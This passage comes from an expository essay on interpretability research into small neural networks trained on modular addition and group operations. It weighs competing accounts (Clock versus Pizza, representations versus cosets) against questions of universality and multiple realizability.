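Zhong and colleagues relied mostly on checks of the network's outputs to show that it doubles the angle. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how the units of the MLP layer do the doubling. They studied networks with constant attention, which give both input numbers the same weight regardless of their values.

Each unit in the layer responds most strongly when the average points at one particular angle, and less as the average turns away. It raises the scores of answers near twice that angle. For 8 + 6, where the average is at 210 degrees, the most active unit is one tuned to 210 degrees, and it raises the score of the answer at 60 degrees. Units tuned to 180 and 240 degrees are a little less active. They give the largest boost to answers at 0 and 120 degrees, respectively, and their combined effect is also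 greatest at 60.

If a network had infinitely many such units, with preferred directions spread evenly round the circle, their total effect would be an integral that equals Clock's score exactly, apart from a constant:

∫ max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

Here φ runs over a full turn and sets each unit's preferred direction. The 2φ in the second factor produces the doubling. Multiplying the whole expression by the length of the average gives Pizza's score.

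A network has a limited number of units, so it approximates the integral the way one estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the error was between 3 and 5 percent, depending on the frequency. They also proved an upper limit on the error from the weights, without trying every pair of inputs. That limit was much higher than the measured error, at 48 to 70 percent, but any limit below 100 percent shows that the explanation captures some of what the layer does.

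### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers in detail. Model A had constant attention and used Pizza, while Model B had ordinary attention and used Clock. (One sentence in their paper swaps the labels.) They devised two measures to distinguish the algorithms.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to a small change in the first number's embedding and to the same change in the second's. The responses are identical in Pizza, because only the sum of the embeddings matters. In Clock they generally differ, because the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37 percent for Model A and 33.36 percent for Model B. On its own, the high value for Model A is weak evidence that the model uses Pizza, since a network with constant attention adds the embeddings almost as soon as it receives them, and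 nearly any algorithm it learned would have symmetric gradients. Zhong and colleagues use the measure mainly to rule out Clock.

Distance irrelevance tests for the extra factor in Pizza's score. It is the variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the variation among all pairs. A value near 0 means that a − b almost determines the score, as expected for Pizza. Model A's value was 0.17 and Model B's was 0.85.

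The researchers also isolated each of Model A's main circles and compared all 205,379 resulting scores with the two formulas. Pizza's formula explained about 99 percent of the variance for each circle, and Clock's explained about 75 percent. Because the two formulas share the factor cos(w(a+b−c)), Clock's would explain about 80 percent of the variance even in a network that followed Pizza's exactly. The 75 percent figure therefore does not mean that Model A is partly a Clock.

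Yip and colleagues found the opposite when they examined a whole network instead of isolated circles. The network had constant attention and doubled angles, as Pizza does, but Clock's formula explained 98 percent of the variance in its scores and Pizza's explained 86 percent. They traced the discrepancy to weaker signals at twice each main frequency, which add a term of the same form as the one from Zhong and colleagues' companion circles. This term raises the right answer's score for inputs where Pizza's signal is weak, so the score depends less on the difference between the inputs. When they counted only the part of the layer's output that comes from absolute values, Pizza's formula explained 99 percent of the variance and Clock's explained 85 percent.

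A network can therefore resemble a Clock in its scores and a Pizza in its mechanism. Zhong and colleagues treat the pattern of scores as the defining feature of Pizza, because different circuits can produce it. That definition does not suit the question of multiple realizability, since two networks with the same pattern of scores may still have different realizers. Researchers also disagree about how fundamental the difference between Clock and Pizza is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) and *On the geometry and topology of representations* argue that they are one algorithm, while *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the mechanism in Nanda and colleagues' networks as Clock.

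### What depends on the design

Radical multiple realizability concerns systems of the same type, but Models A and B have different designs. To study designs between the two, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate that sets the mix of constant and ordinary attention, where 0 gives Model A's design and 1 gives Model B's. They trained many one-layer networks with randomly chosen rates, first at a width of 128 (the number of values in each embedding) and then at widths from 32 to 512.

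Among the networks with circular embeddings, those with low attention rates mostly learned Pizza and those with high rates mostly learned Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. In wider networks the transition came at a higher rate. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to extra width improving the other layers more than attention, whose weights remain single numbers. "After several tries", they also found a Pizza in a network of width 1,024 with ordinary attention, so Pizza does not require constant attention.

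A defender of the radical thesis can argue that networks with attention rates of 0.4 and 0.6 are hardly different types of system, and that two human brains probably differ by more than that. If so small a change can switch the algorithm, a researcher who has studied one network may be badly wrong about a very similar one. But the switch is fairly predictable from a network's attention rate and width, except near the transition, and the radical thesis was supposed to rule out that kind of generalization.

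The networks that this comparison leaves out are better evidence for the defender. Only 34.31 percent of the one-layer networks that solved the task had circular embeddings by the researchers' standard. The figures for networks with two, three and four layers were 9.95, 11.55 and 6.08 percent. Some of the networks without circular embeddings had embeddings that formed lines or twisting curves in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms for later study.

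Some of those networks may have circles. A network passes the test if each of the four main directions in which its embeddings vary follows a single frequency. If two circles are about the same size, one direction can mix both, and the network will fail. Nanda and colleagues looked for frequencies directly and found a version of Clock in every network that had learned the task with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), including networks with two layers. However, they mostly used larger values of p and usually trained on a smaller share of the pairs, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Until someone works out what the non-circular networks compute, they are only possible examples of further realizers.

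### What depends on the seed

Zhong and colleagues' main experiment cannot isolate the effect of the seed, because the attention rate also changed from run to run. Their "several tries" at a width of 1,024 suggest that networks with identical settings can turn out differently, but they do not report how many tries they made or what the other networks learned. *On the geometry and topology of representations* provides more evidence. It applied the two measures to many networks of each design. Those with ordinary attention covered a wide range on both measures and overlapped with those that had constant attention. Seeds therefore affect how Clock-like a network looks on these measures, whether or not they change its algorithm.

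The clearest effect of the seed is on the frequencies. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks with the same design and p = 113, changing only the seed. All five used Clock, with these frequencies out of a possible 56:

| Network | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

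Three frequencies (31, 42 and 52) each appear in two networks. We would expect about this much overlap if each network's frequencies were chosen at random.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with constant attention and p = 59. The seed set both the starting weights and the choice of training pairs. Most of the networks used three to five frequencies, spread roughly evenly over the possible values. The mechanism was more consistent than the frequencies: in 100 of the networks, each unit's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, as the explanation requires. In 78 of those 100, the doubling relation also held closely at every frequency. In another 27 networks, fewer than 10 of the 512 units had mismatched frequencies. The researchers concluded that the mechanism appears in most of the networks, but it may not describe the rest.

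He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how the seed determines the frequencies. At the start of training, each unit's random weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts strongest and has input and output weights closest to the right relation grows exponentially faster than the rest until it dominates the unit. In their networks, which had 512 units and p = 23, the units covered all 11 possible frequencies. In networks that large for the task, a new seed should mostly change which unit carries which frequency, which is little more than a reordering of the units.

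In smaller networks, the choice of frequencies is a real but limited difference. When p is prime, a circle with a frequency of 3 has the same numbers as one with a frequency of 1, in a different order, and the network uses both in the same way. Nanda and colleagues' five seeds produced one realizer if we describe the networks by their algorithm and five if we include the frequencies, which makes this a simple case of weak universality.

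A researcher can predict from the coarser description alone that a constant-attention network left with a single circle will fail on numbers that are nearly opposite on it, but needs the circle's frequency to predict which pairs those are. With p = 59, a Pizza network left with only its frequency-3 circle will have trouble with 10 + 0, while one left with only its frequency-17 circle will have trouble with other pairs. The researcher cannot infer the second network's frequencies from the first, but can measure them from the second network's embeddings and apply the same formula.

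## Whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm

Clock and Pizza are an influential counterexample to universality because the networks give identical answers. Two papers from 2025 reject the counterexample. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all the networks follow one abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that Clock and Pizza networks also arrange pairs of numbers in the same shape. If the papers are right, Clock and Pizza, which looked like two realizers of one function, are a single realizer described in two ways.

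### Adding by remainders

The Chinese Remainder Theorem lets us replace one sum with several smaller ones. Take 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock, and split 12 into 3 × 4. 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 6 leaves 0, so their sum leaves 2. Their remainders when divided by 4 are 0 and 2, so the sum again leaves 2. The numbers below 12 that leave 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and the numbers that leave 2 when divided by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so 8 + 6 is 2 on the clock. The theorem guarantees exactly one such number as long as the factors, here 3 and 4, share no divisor except 1.

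Each list is a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder, and a wave can pick it out. On the 12-hour clock, a cosine with a frequency of 4 repeats every 3 hours, so if it peaks at 2, it also peaks at 5, 8 and 11. A cosine with a frequency of 3 that peaks at 2 also peaks at 6 and 10. The sum of the two waves is 2 at hour 2, 1 at hours 5 and 11, and at most 0.5 at every other hour.

Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, which is prime, so the numbers can't be divided into smaller exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets. One of the main circles in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network has a frequency of 44, which is equivalent to 15 because 44 steps forward round 59 positions end in the same place as 15 steps back. A cosine with a frequency of 15 nearly repeats every 4 numbers. If it peaks at 10, its value is still 0.99 at 6 and 14, and 0.98 at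 2 and 18. The approximate coset around 10 consists of the numbers that are a few steps of 4 away from it. A network with approximate cosets adds up the waves from all its frequencies and chooses the number with the highest total, because it can't find the answer by looking for the only number on every list.

### The simple-neuron model

This account depends on a formula for what the neurons in a network's first MLP layer compute. A simple neuron has one frequency, and before it replaces negative values with zero, its total is

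cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ determine which values of a and b produce the highest total. The neuron then raises the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). On the 12-hour clock, for example, a neuron with peaks at a = 8 and b = 6 raises the score of 2 the most. The formula doesn't multiply a wave in a by a wave in b. Clock requires that product, and Nanda and colleagues had included it in their description of the neurons.

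McCracken and colleagues fitted the formula to MLPs and to both of Zhong and colleagues' transformer designs, with one to four layers. They trained ten networks in each of many training settings, then replaced the neurons with the fitted waves. In a large share of the settings, none of the ten networks lost accuracy. Simple neurons were enough for every layer of the MLPs. They also fitted the first layer of the transformers well, but many neurons in later layers needed waves in a + b as well, the form of Clock's result.

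A good cosine fit does not fully rule out neurons of other shapes. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that networks built from square waves, which jump between two values, can also solve the task if they have enough neurons. A cosine accounts for 81 percent of a square wave's variance, so only a fit well above that figure favours the cosine.

The argument that neurons computing waves are working with remainders is weaker than the evidence that they compute waves. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but their definition of an approximate coset allows almost any number of steps. With 29 steps of 4 in each direction, the approximate coset around 10 contains all 59 numbers. They acknowledge that any neuron that computes a sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. The theorem therefore adds little to the finding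 that the neurons compute waves.

A better test is whether networks trained with a composite modulus use frequencies that give exact cosets more often than other frequencies. With a modulus of 66 (2 × 3 × 11), every design they trained did, and they call this strong evidence for their account. With a modulus of 91 (7 × 13), they trained MLPs from 100,000 seeds and found every frequency about equally often. They report that this result led them to the idea of approximate cosets. Since their account fits both results, neither gives it much support.

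The language model Llama 3.1 8B provides a clearer case of addition by remainders than these small networks do. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* (2026) describes a group of neurons in the model that performs addition. Some of these neurons specialize in the remainder after dividing by 2 and others in the remainder after dividing by 5. Since 10 is 2 × 5, those two remainders determine the last digit of a sum.

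### How many frequencies a network needs

McCracken and colleagues also argue that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Each frequency gives many wrong answers a low score. Suppose each new frequency eliminates half of the remaining wrong answers. Six frequencies would then be enough for a modulus of 59, and doubling the modulus would require only one more.

Their calculation assumes that a network picks m frequencies at random, and that each one adds 1 to the right answer's score. For a modulus of n, the right answer then beats every wrong answer by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, if

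m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a probability of one half and a δ of about 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln n. The bound is 4.1 for a modulus of 59 and only 8.2 for a modulus of 3,481, the square of 59. These figures are rough because the derivation relies on an approximation that is poor for many wrong answers. But the number of frequencies in trained transformers did grow roughly logarithmically with the modulus, for moduli up to about 4,000.

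This result does not help decide whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm or two. The scores in the calculation are sums of cos(w(a+b−c)), which is Clock's formula, so someone who thinks they are two can accept every step. Not all networks use so few frequencies. A one-layer MLP without a learned embedding uses every possible frequency, about 29 for a modulus of 59. Adding an embedding or a second layer reduces the number sharply, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

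### Discs and tori

*On the geometry and topology of representations* makes a more specific argument about the shape that a group of simple neurons with the same frequency gives to the inputs. Each pair (a, b) produces one total per neuron, and we can treat the list of these totals as a point in space. The points for all the pairs form the shape.

Expanding the formula for a simple neuron gives

cos φ₁ cos wa − sin φ₁ sin wa + cos φ₂ cos wb − sin φ₂ sin wb

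Every neuron's total is therefore a weighted sum of the same four numbers: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The first two place a on a circle, and the last two place b on another. Together they place the pair on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where each input sets the position along one of the two directions around the surface.

If every neuron has equal phases, the four numbers combine into two:

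cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb)

The expressions in brackets are the coordinates of the sum of the two embeddings, which is twice the average that Pizza uses. These sums fill a disc, which is a linear projection of the torus because each of the disc's two coordinates is the sum of two of the torus's four coordinates.

The theorem that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove mainly assumes that the neurons are simple, that the two phases follow the same distribution, and that the pairs of phases cover an area rather than a few isolated values. Equal phases then give a disc, and any others give a torus. Taken literally, the last assumption rules out equal phases, since those pairs lie on a line, but the proof needs only phases that vary continuously. The heading of the torus case mentions independent phases, but the case covers all phases that are not perfectly correlated.

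Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that Clock cannot occur under these assumptions, but this follows almost directly from the first assumption, since a simple neuron adds waves and never multiplies them. The case against Clock therefore depends on what trained networks contain.

### What the trained networks contain

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Zhong and colleagues' own networks, Models A and B, and took one group of neurons from each, with a frequency of 17 in the Pizza network and 21 in the Clock network. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points formed a disc.

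This result implies that Model B's phases are nearly equal in the group examined. If the phases were 11 degrees apart, in one direction for half the neurons and in the other direction for the rest, a disc would account for about 99 percent of the variance. If they were 90 degrees apart, it would account for only half.

The disc in Model A is expected, since constant attention adds the embeddings almost immediately. Model B's attention layer could have done something else, so its disc is the main evidence for the unification. However, that evidence comes from one group of neurons in one network.

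For a broader test, they compared four designs. Two were Zhong and colleagues' transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two were MLPs, one that adds the embeddings (MLP-Add) and one that keeps them side by side (MLP-Concat). The main text gives 703 as the total number of networks, but the appendices give 703 for each design, which would make 2,812. For each neuron, they recorded the pair of inputs that made it most active. If a neuron's phases are equal, the two inputs are equal too.

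They compared the resulting distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. Beside their plots, they report distances between the two attention designs of 0.0237 for the most active input pair and 0.0181 for the centre of each neuron's activity. The appendix gives slightly different figures for the same comparisons. The table shows the appendix figures, along with those for the other designs.

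| Designs compared | Distance, most active pair | Distance, centre of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.0338 | 0.0210 |
| Constant attention and MLP-Add | 0.0968 | 0.0583 |
| Ordinary attention and MLP-Add | 0.1239 | 0.0689 |
| Constant attention and MLP-Concat | 0.1987 | 0.2126 |
| Ordinary attention and MLP-Concat | 0.1723 | 0.1947 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.2889 | 0.2614 |

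In both sets of figures, the two attention designs are much closer to each other than to MLP-Concat. The difference between them is still statistically significant, and the neurons in networks with ordinary attention deviate slightly more from equal phases.

The researchers also computed Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, its loops and the hollow spaces it encloses. These are 1, 0 and 0 for a disc, 1, 1 and 0 for a circle, and 1, 2 and 1 for a torus. They trained 100 networks of each design with one, two and three layers. In the first layer, both attention designs and MLP-Add mostly produced discs, while MLP-Concat produced tori. In later layers, the attention designs and MLP-Add produced discs or circles, while MLP-Concat changed directly from tori to circles.

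Betti numbers are too coarse to identify an algorithm, because a disc, a solid ball and a single point all have the same ones. The method used to estimate them also made some of the final scores look like discs when they should have been circles. In every such case the researchers checked by hand, it had missed a small hole.

### Why the old measures separated the models

If Models A and B are so alike, the unification has to explain why Zhong and colleagues' two measures gave such different values for them. The phases provide much of the answer. Consider a large group of simple neurons with the same frequency, whose peaks are spread evenly round the circle. Their combined score for an answer c is proportional to

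average of |cos((w(a−b) + φ₁ − φ₂)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

where the average is over the neurons. With equal phases this is Pizza's score. With independent phases, the first factor averages 0.64 for every pair of inputs, which leaves Clock's score multiplied by a constant. The table gives the first factor for three sums on the 12-hour clock.

| Sum | Equal phases | Phases 11° apart, in either direction | Independent phases |
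|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 8 + 6 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 8 + 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

A network can therefore produce Clock's pattern of scores without an attention layer that multiplies the inputs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network of simple neurons with independent phases gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows.

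Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance only detect whether the phases are unequal. Their evidence is that MLP-Add and MLP-Concat, which have no attention layer, score near opposite extremes on both measures, while the networks with ordinary attention are spread out between them. On this view, Clock and Pizza are the ends of a scale, and Zhong and colleagues' dividing line, a distance irrelevance of about 0.4, has no special meaning.

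The old measures still separate the two attention designs. The distance between their distributions is 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which the appendix labels a very strong difference, and 0.208 for distance irrelevance. A large distance means the designs are easy to tell apart, but they may not differ by much. But the appendix also concludes that both designs are "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that both form the disc that vector addition produces.

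Model B is also harder to explain than the general pattern. Its nearly equal phases should make it a Pizza, yet its distance irrelevance is 0.85. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that networks with ordinary attention reach high distance irrelevance partly by learning frequencies that compensate for one another's weak inputs. However, Zhong and colleagues had tested Model B with one circle at a time, so no other circle could compensate. Its accuracy still did not depend on a − b, while Model A's fell to zero for some values of a − b.

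The attention layer may be responsible. In networks with ordinary attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some first-layer neurons that respond to a wave in a + b as well as to separate waves in a and b. They describe attention as a weak source of the a + b wave, which is what Clock computes. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues later summarized both arguments in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, writing that both designs contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions later. This is more plausible than the claim that Clock does not occur naturally. It implies that Zhong and colleagues were wrong to treat Model B as a pure Clock, but not that its attention layer does the same job as Model A's.

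### Whether a shared shape is a shared algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all four designs compute the same map, from the torus of input pairs to the circle of answers, through different intermediate shapes. But that map is modular addition itself, so any network that places its inputs and answers on circles has to compute it. Clock and Pizza would both compute it even if they were as different as Zhong and colleagues thought. An algorithm is a way of getting from the torus to the circle, so whether Clock and Pizza are one algorithm depends on the intermediate shapes.

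They also suggest that universality may mean that networks recover either one universal shape or a linear projection of it. This requirement is so weak that even a network that did not use b would meet it, since the circle for a is also a linear projection of the torus.

Projection can also lose information. The sums that Pizza confuses on the 12-hour clock, 8 + 2, 7 + 1 and 9 + 3, all map to the centre of the disc but to separate points on the torus. With a single frequency, a torus network can therefore distinguish them, but a disc network cannot. A description that covers both networks is too coarse to predict this failure, so by the standard of prediction and intervention the disc and the torus are different mechanisms. The unification reduces the difference between Models A and B but highlights another, between networks that add the embeddings and networks that keep them separate.

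McCracken and colleagues concede that their shared procedure is abstract. They compare it to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features it uses. In an appendix they place the shared solution at Marr's computational level, which describes the problem a system solves. Networks that perform the same task match at that level even if their algorithms differ. But the shared procedure also requires waves of a few frequencies, which the task does not specify, so it is better understood as a coarse description of an algorithm. Under that description, Clock and Pizza count as the same algorithm.

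### Networks without circles

About two thirds of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained failed their test for circular embeddings, and these could be further realizers. McCracken and colleagues say they have solved this problem. They plotted the principal components of the embeddings two at a time for a network with a modulus of 91. Two components with the same frequency formed a circle, while two with different frequencies, such as 35 and 8, formed one of the twisting curves that Zhong and colleagues had reported.

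This explains how a network with circles can produce strange plots, but not why so many networks failed the test. The test checks each component separately, so a network whose components have frequencies of 35, 35, 8 and 8 would pass, even if plotting the first component against the third produced an odd shape. The networks that failed must have had components that mixed frequencies or did not follow a wave.

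The fits to individual neurons are more relevant because they do not require the embeddings to pass any test. McCracken and colleagues used Zhong and colleagues' designs and found simple neurons in the first layer across many settings and seeds. If most such networks have embeddings that fail the test, many of the networks McCracken and colleagues fitted probably do too. Some of the supposedly non-circular networks therefore likely use ordinary waves, but nobody has fitted the neurons of the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, including Zhong and colleagues'.

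### One algorithm, different circuits

Despite the unification, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) still treat Pizza as a separate algorithm in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They trained MLPs on addition modulo 31, checked which frequencies the networks used, and fitted a wave-based formula to the networks' scores. They concluded that all the networks that solved the task used the same wave-based computation, and that it was not Pizza. The phase account also predicts this result, because these networks receive the two numbers side by side, as MLP-Concat does.

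Their main experiment shows how much networks can differ while using the same algorithm. They changed the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. Under a standard rule, the networks relied on the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. When they gave every neuron an equally strong learning signal, the figure rose to about 254, but the networks still used the same kind of waves and were nearly as accurate.

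The difference affects how a network responds to intervention. Networks that spread the work over more neurons were more robust when researchers deleted some at random. Those that concentrated it in fewer neurons later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been almost idle. So even networks that share an algorithm can have circuits that differ in ways that matter to an engineer. But the number of neurons in use depended mainly on the learning rule and changed little from seed to seed, so one could estimate it for one of these networks by studying another trained by the same rule.

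## What networks learn for other group operations

Modular addition belongs to a family of tasks called group operations, which allow a broader test of universality. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members to give a member of the set. The rule must be associative, one member (the identity) must leave every other member unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it.

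The six ways of shuffling three cups in a row form a group. One leaves the cups where they are, three swap two cups, and two shift every cup one place left or right, with the cup at the end moving to the other end. We combine two shuffles by doing one after the other, and the order matters. If we start with ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

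A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. It is irreducible if it does not split into smaller representations. The group of six shuffles has three irreducible representations, which Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *Sequential Group Composition* with the symmetries of a triangle. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every shuffle. The sign representation assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The standard representation puts the three places at the corners of an equilateral triangle, so that swaps become reflections and shuffles that move all three cups become rotations by 120 or 240 degrees. Each reflection or rotation is written as a two-by-two matrix.

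### The representation account

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks combine two members of a group, a and b, by multiplying their matrices:

1. Turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply these to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

If c is the right answer, the last product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. With the standard representation of the three-cup group, the right answer scores 2, the two answers that differ from it by a rotation score −1, and the three that differ by a reflection score 0. The sign representation is not enough on its own to identify the right answer, because it gives the same score to the two answers that differ by a rotation.

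In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice Clock's score. Each frequency is a separate irreducible representation, so Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

Chughtai and colleagues most closely studied a network that combined pairs of the 120 shuffles of five objects, using one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Seven neurons used the sign representation, 119 used the standard representation, here made of four-by-four matrices, and the other two were never active. The traces of the two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched ρ(ab) in the standard representation made the network perform worse than guessing.

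### Strong and weak universality

Chughtai and colleagues tested universality by treating irreducible representations as the features and how the weights use them as the circuits. Strong universality predicts that all networks trained on a given group learn the same representations, while weak universality allows each run to learn different ones.

Chughtai et al. trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each. The groups were addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, all shuffles of five and of six objects, and the even shuffles of five objects. They also trained MLPs from 50 seeds on all shuffles of five objects.

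"A Toy Model of Universality" concludes that every network used the same algorithm but that the representations varied, which supports weak universality and counts against the strong form. The group of permutations of five objects has six nontrivial irreducible representations. Over the 50 seeds, networks learned the sign and standard representations most often, three others less often, and the largest one never. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, although the transformers had more parameters.

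This variety supports the radical thesis only to a limited extent. Any combination of the six representations can solve the task except the sign representation alone, so there are 62 such combinations. We can list them all before training any network, which is impossible for Fodor's example of everything that could serve as money. However, studying one network would not tell us which combination the next one uses.

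### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on shuffles of five and six objects and described a different algorithm. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except with the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers.

Their account uses subgroups, which are parts of a group that are themselves groups. For example, of the six shuffles of three cups, the two that leave the cup in place 1 where it is form a subgroup. The two that move that cup to place 2 form a coset of the subgroup, as do the two that move it to place 3.

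According to Stander and colleagues, the networks mostly identify which cosets contain the answer. In a version with three cups, one neuron might detect whether the cup that starts in place 1 ends in place 3. Suppose the first shuffle moves this cup to place k, and the second moves whatever is in place m to place 3. Then the cup ends in place 3 only if k = m. The neuron adds two numbers, one from each row of the table.

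| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number from the first shuffle, by the value of k | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Number from the second shuffle, by the value of m | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The total is zero exactly when k = m. A positive total means that the cup does not end in place 3, so the active neuron lowers the score of every answer that puts it there. The neuron replaces negative totals with zero, so it misses the mismatches that produce them, but other neurons make up for this. There are nine such questions for three cups and 25 for five objects, and together their answers identify the shuffle.

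In 126 of 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects, deleting every neuron whose values did not cluster by coset left the accuracy unchanged. Stander and colleagues also had each neuron output the absolute value of its summed inputs, so that it would respond to every mismatch. This change reduced the average error from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts this improvement, while the representation account gives no reason to expect it.

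*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* takes these results to refute the claim that networks universally use the representation algorithm. If the two teams had studied different designs, a reader might have concluded that the designs use different algorithms. But two explanations are evidence of two realizers only if each is right about its own networks. If either is wrong, the networks may use the same algorithm even though the explanations differ.

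The number of realizers can depend on how the circuits are explained. Stander and colleagues found circuits that used the same kind of subgroup but different irreducible representations in different runs. These count as different circuits under the representation account but as one circuit under the coset account.

### One circuit, two descriptions

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both teams had described parts of the same circuit. The standard representation of the three-cup group moves the corners of a triangle onto one another. Wu and colleagues use the term ρ-set for a set of points that a representation rearranges in this way. If we project the corners onto a line parallel to one side, they land at 2, 0 and −2 on a suitable scale. These are the numbers in the cup-tracking neuron. They come from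 the representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues would expect, and are the same for every shuffle in a coset, as Stander and colleagues would expect. Wu and colleagues prove that any neuron weights with both properties come from a ρ-set.

The earlier coset account does not explain why networks avoid numbers like 5, 1 and 0, which would also reveal whether k = m but do not add up to zero as the projected corners do. The earlier representation account does not explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

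Wu and colleagues' circuit has at least one neuron for every pair of points in the ρ-set, so at least nine for three cups. Suppose each active neuron subtracts its activation from the scores of the answers it rules out and adds half that amount to the scores of the others. The table compares the resulting scores with the traces, which I have doubled to match the scale of the scores.

| Possible answer | Doubled trace | ρ-set circuit |
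|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 4 | 4 |
| Two that differ by a rotation | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| Three that differ by a reflection | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −2 |

The traces explain 80 percent of the variance in the circuit's scores, even though the circuit has no separate step that multiplies the two inputs' matrices. A close fit between traces and scores, like the one Chughtai and colleagues found, is therefore weak evidence that a network has such a step.

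The new account also explains why, in the earlier results, networks trained on permutations of five objects learned the standard representation much more often than a variant that multiplies it by the sign of the permutation, even though both have matrices of the same size. A complete circuit for the standard representation needs only 25 neurons because its smallest ρ-set has 5 points, while the variant needs 100 because its smallest ρ-set has 10. The choice of representation is therefore less arbitrary than it first appeared.

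### Results for other groups

Later studies also found cosets in networks trained on dihedral groups, which consist of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon. McCracken, Wei and colleagues, in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, report that neurons' values cluster by coset or approximate coset. *Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication* describes a single algorithm for both MLPs and transformers, in which each cluster of neurons narrows down the answer and the output layer combines the results. McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, found a multidimensional version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem in networks trained on another family of groups. The teams overlapped, so their agreement about cosets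 is not independent confirmation.

A forum post, *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, compared the representation and coset accounts on a dihedral group and another group whose representations have the same traces. Over 105 seeds, the networks' activations revealed the answer's coset no better than the representations the networks used. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that the two descriptions overlap. But the test covered only normal subgroups, for which the cosets of the two inputs determine the coset of the answer, and the subgroups in Stander and colleagues' main circuit are not normal.

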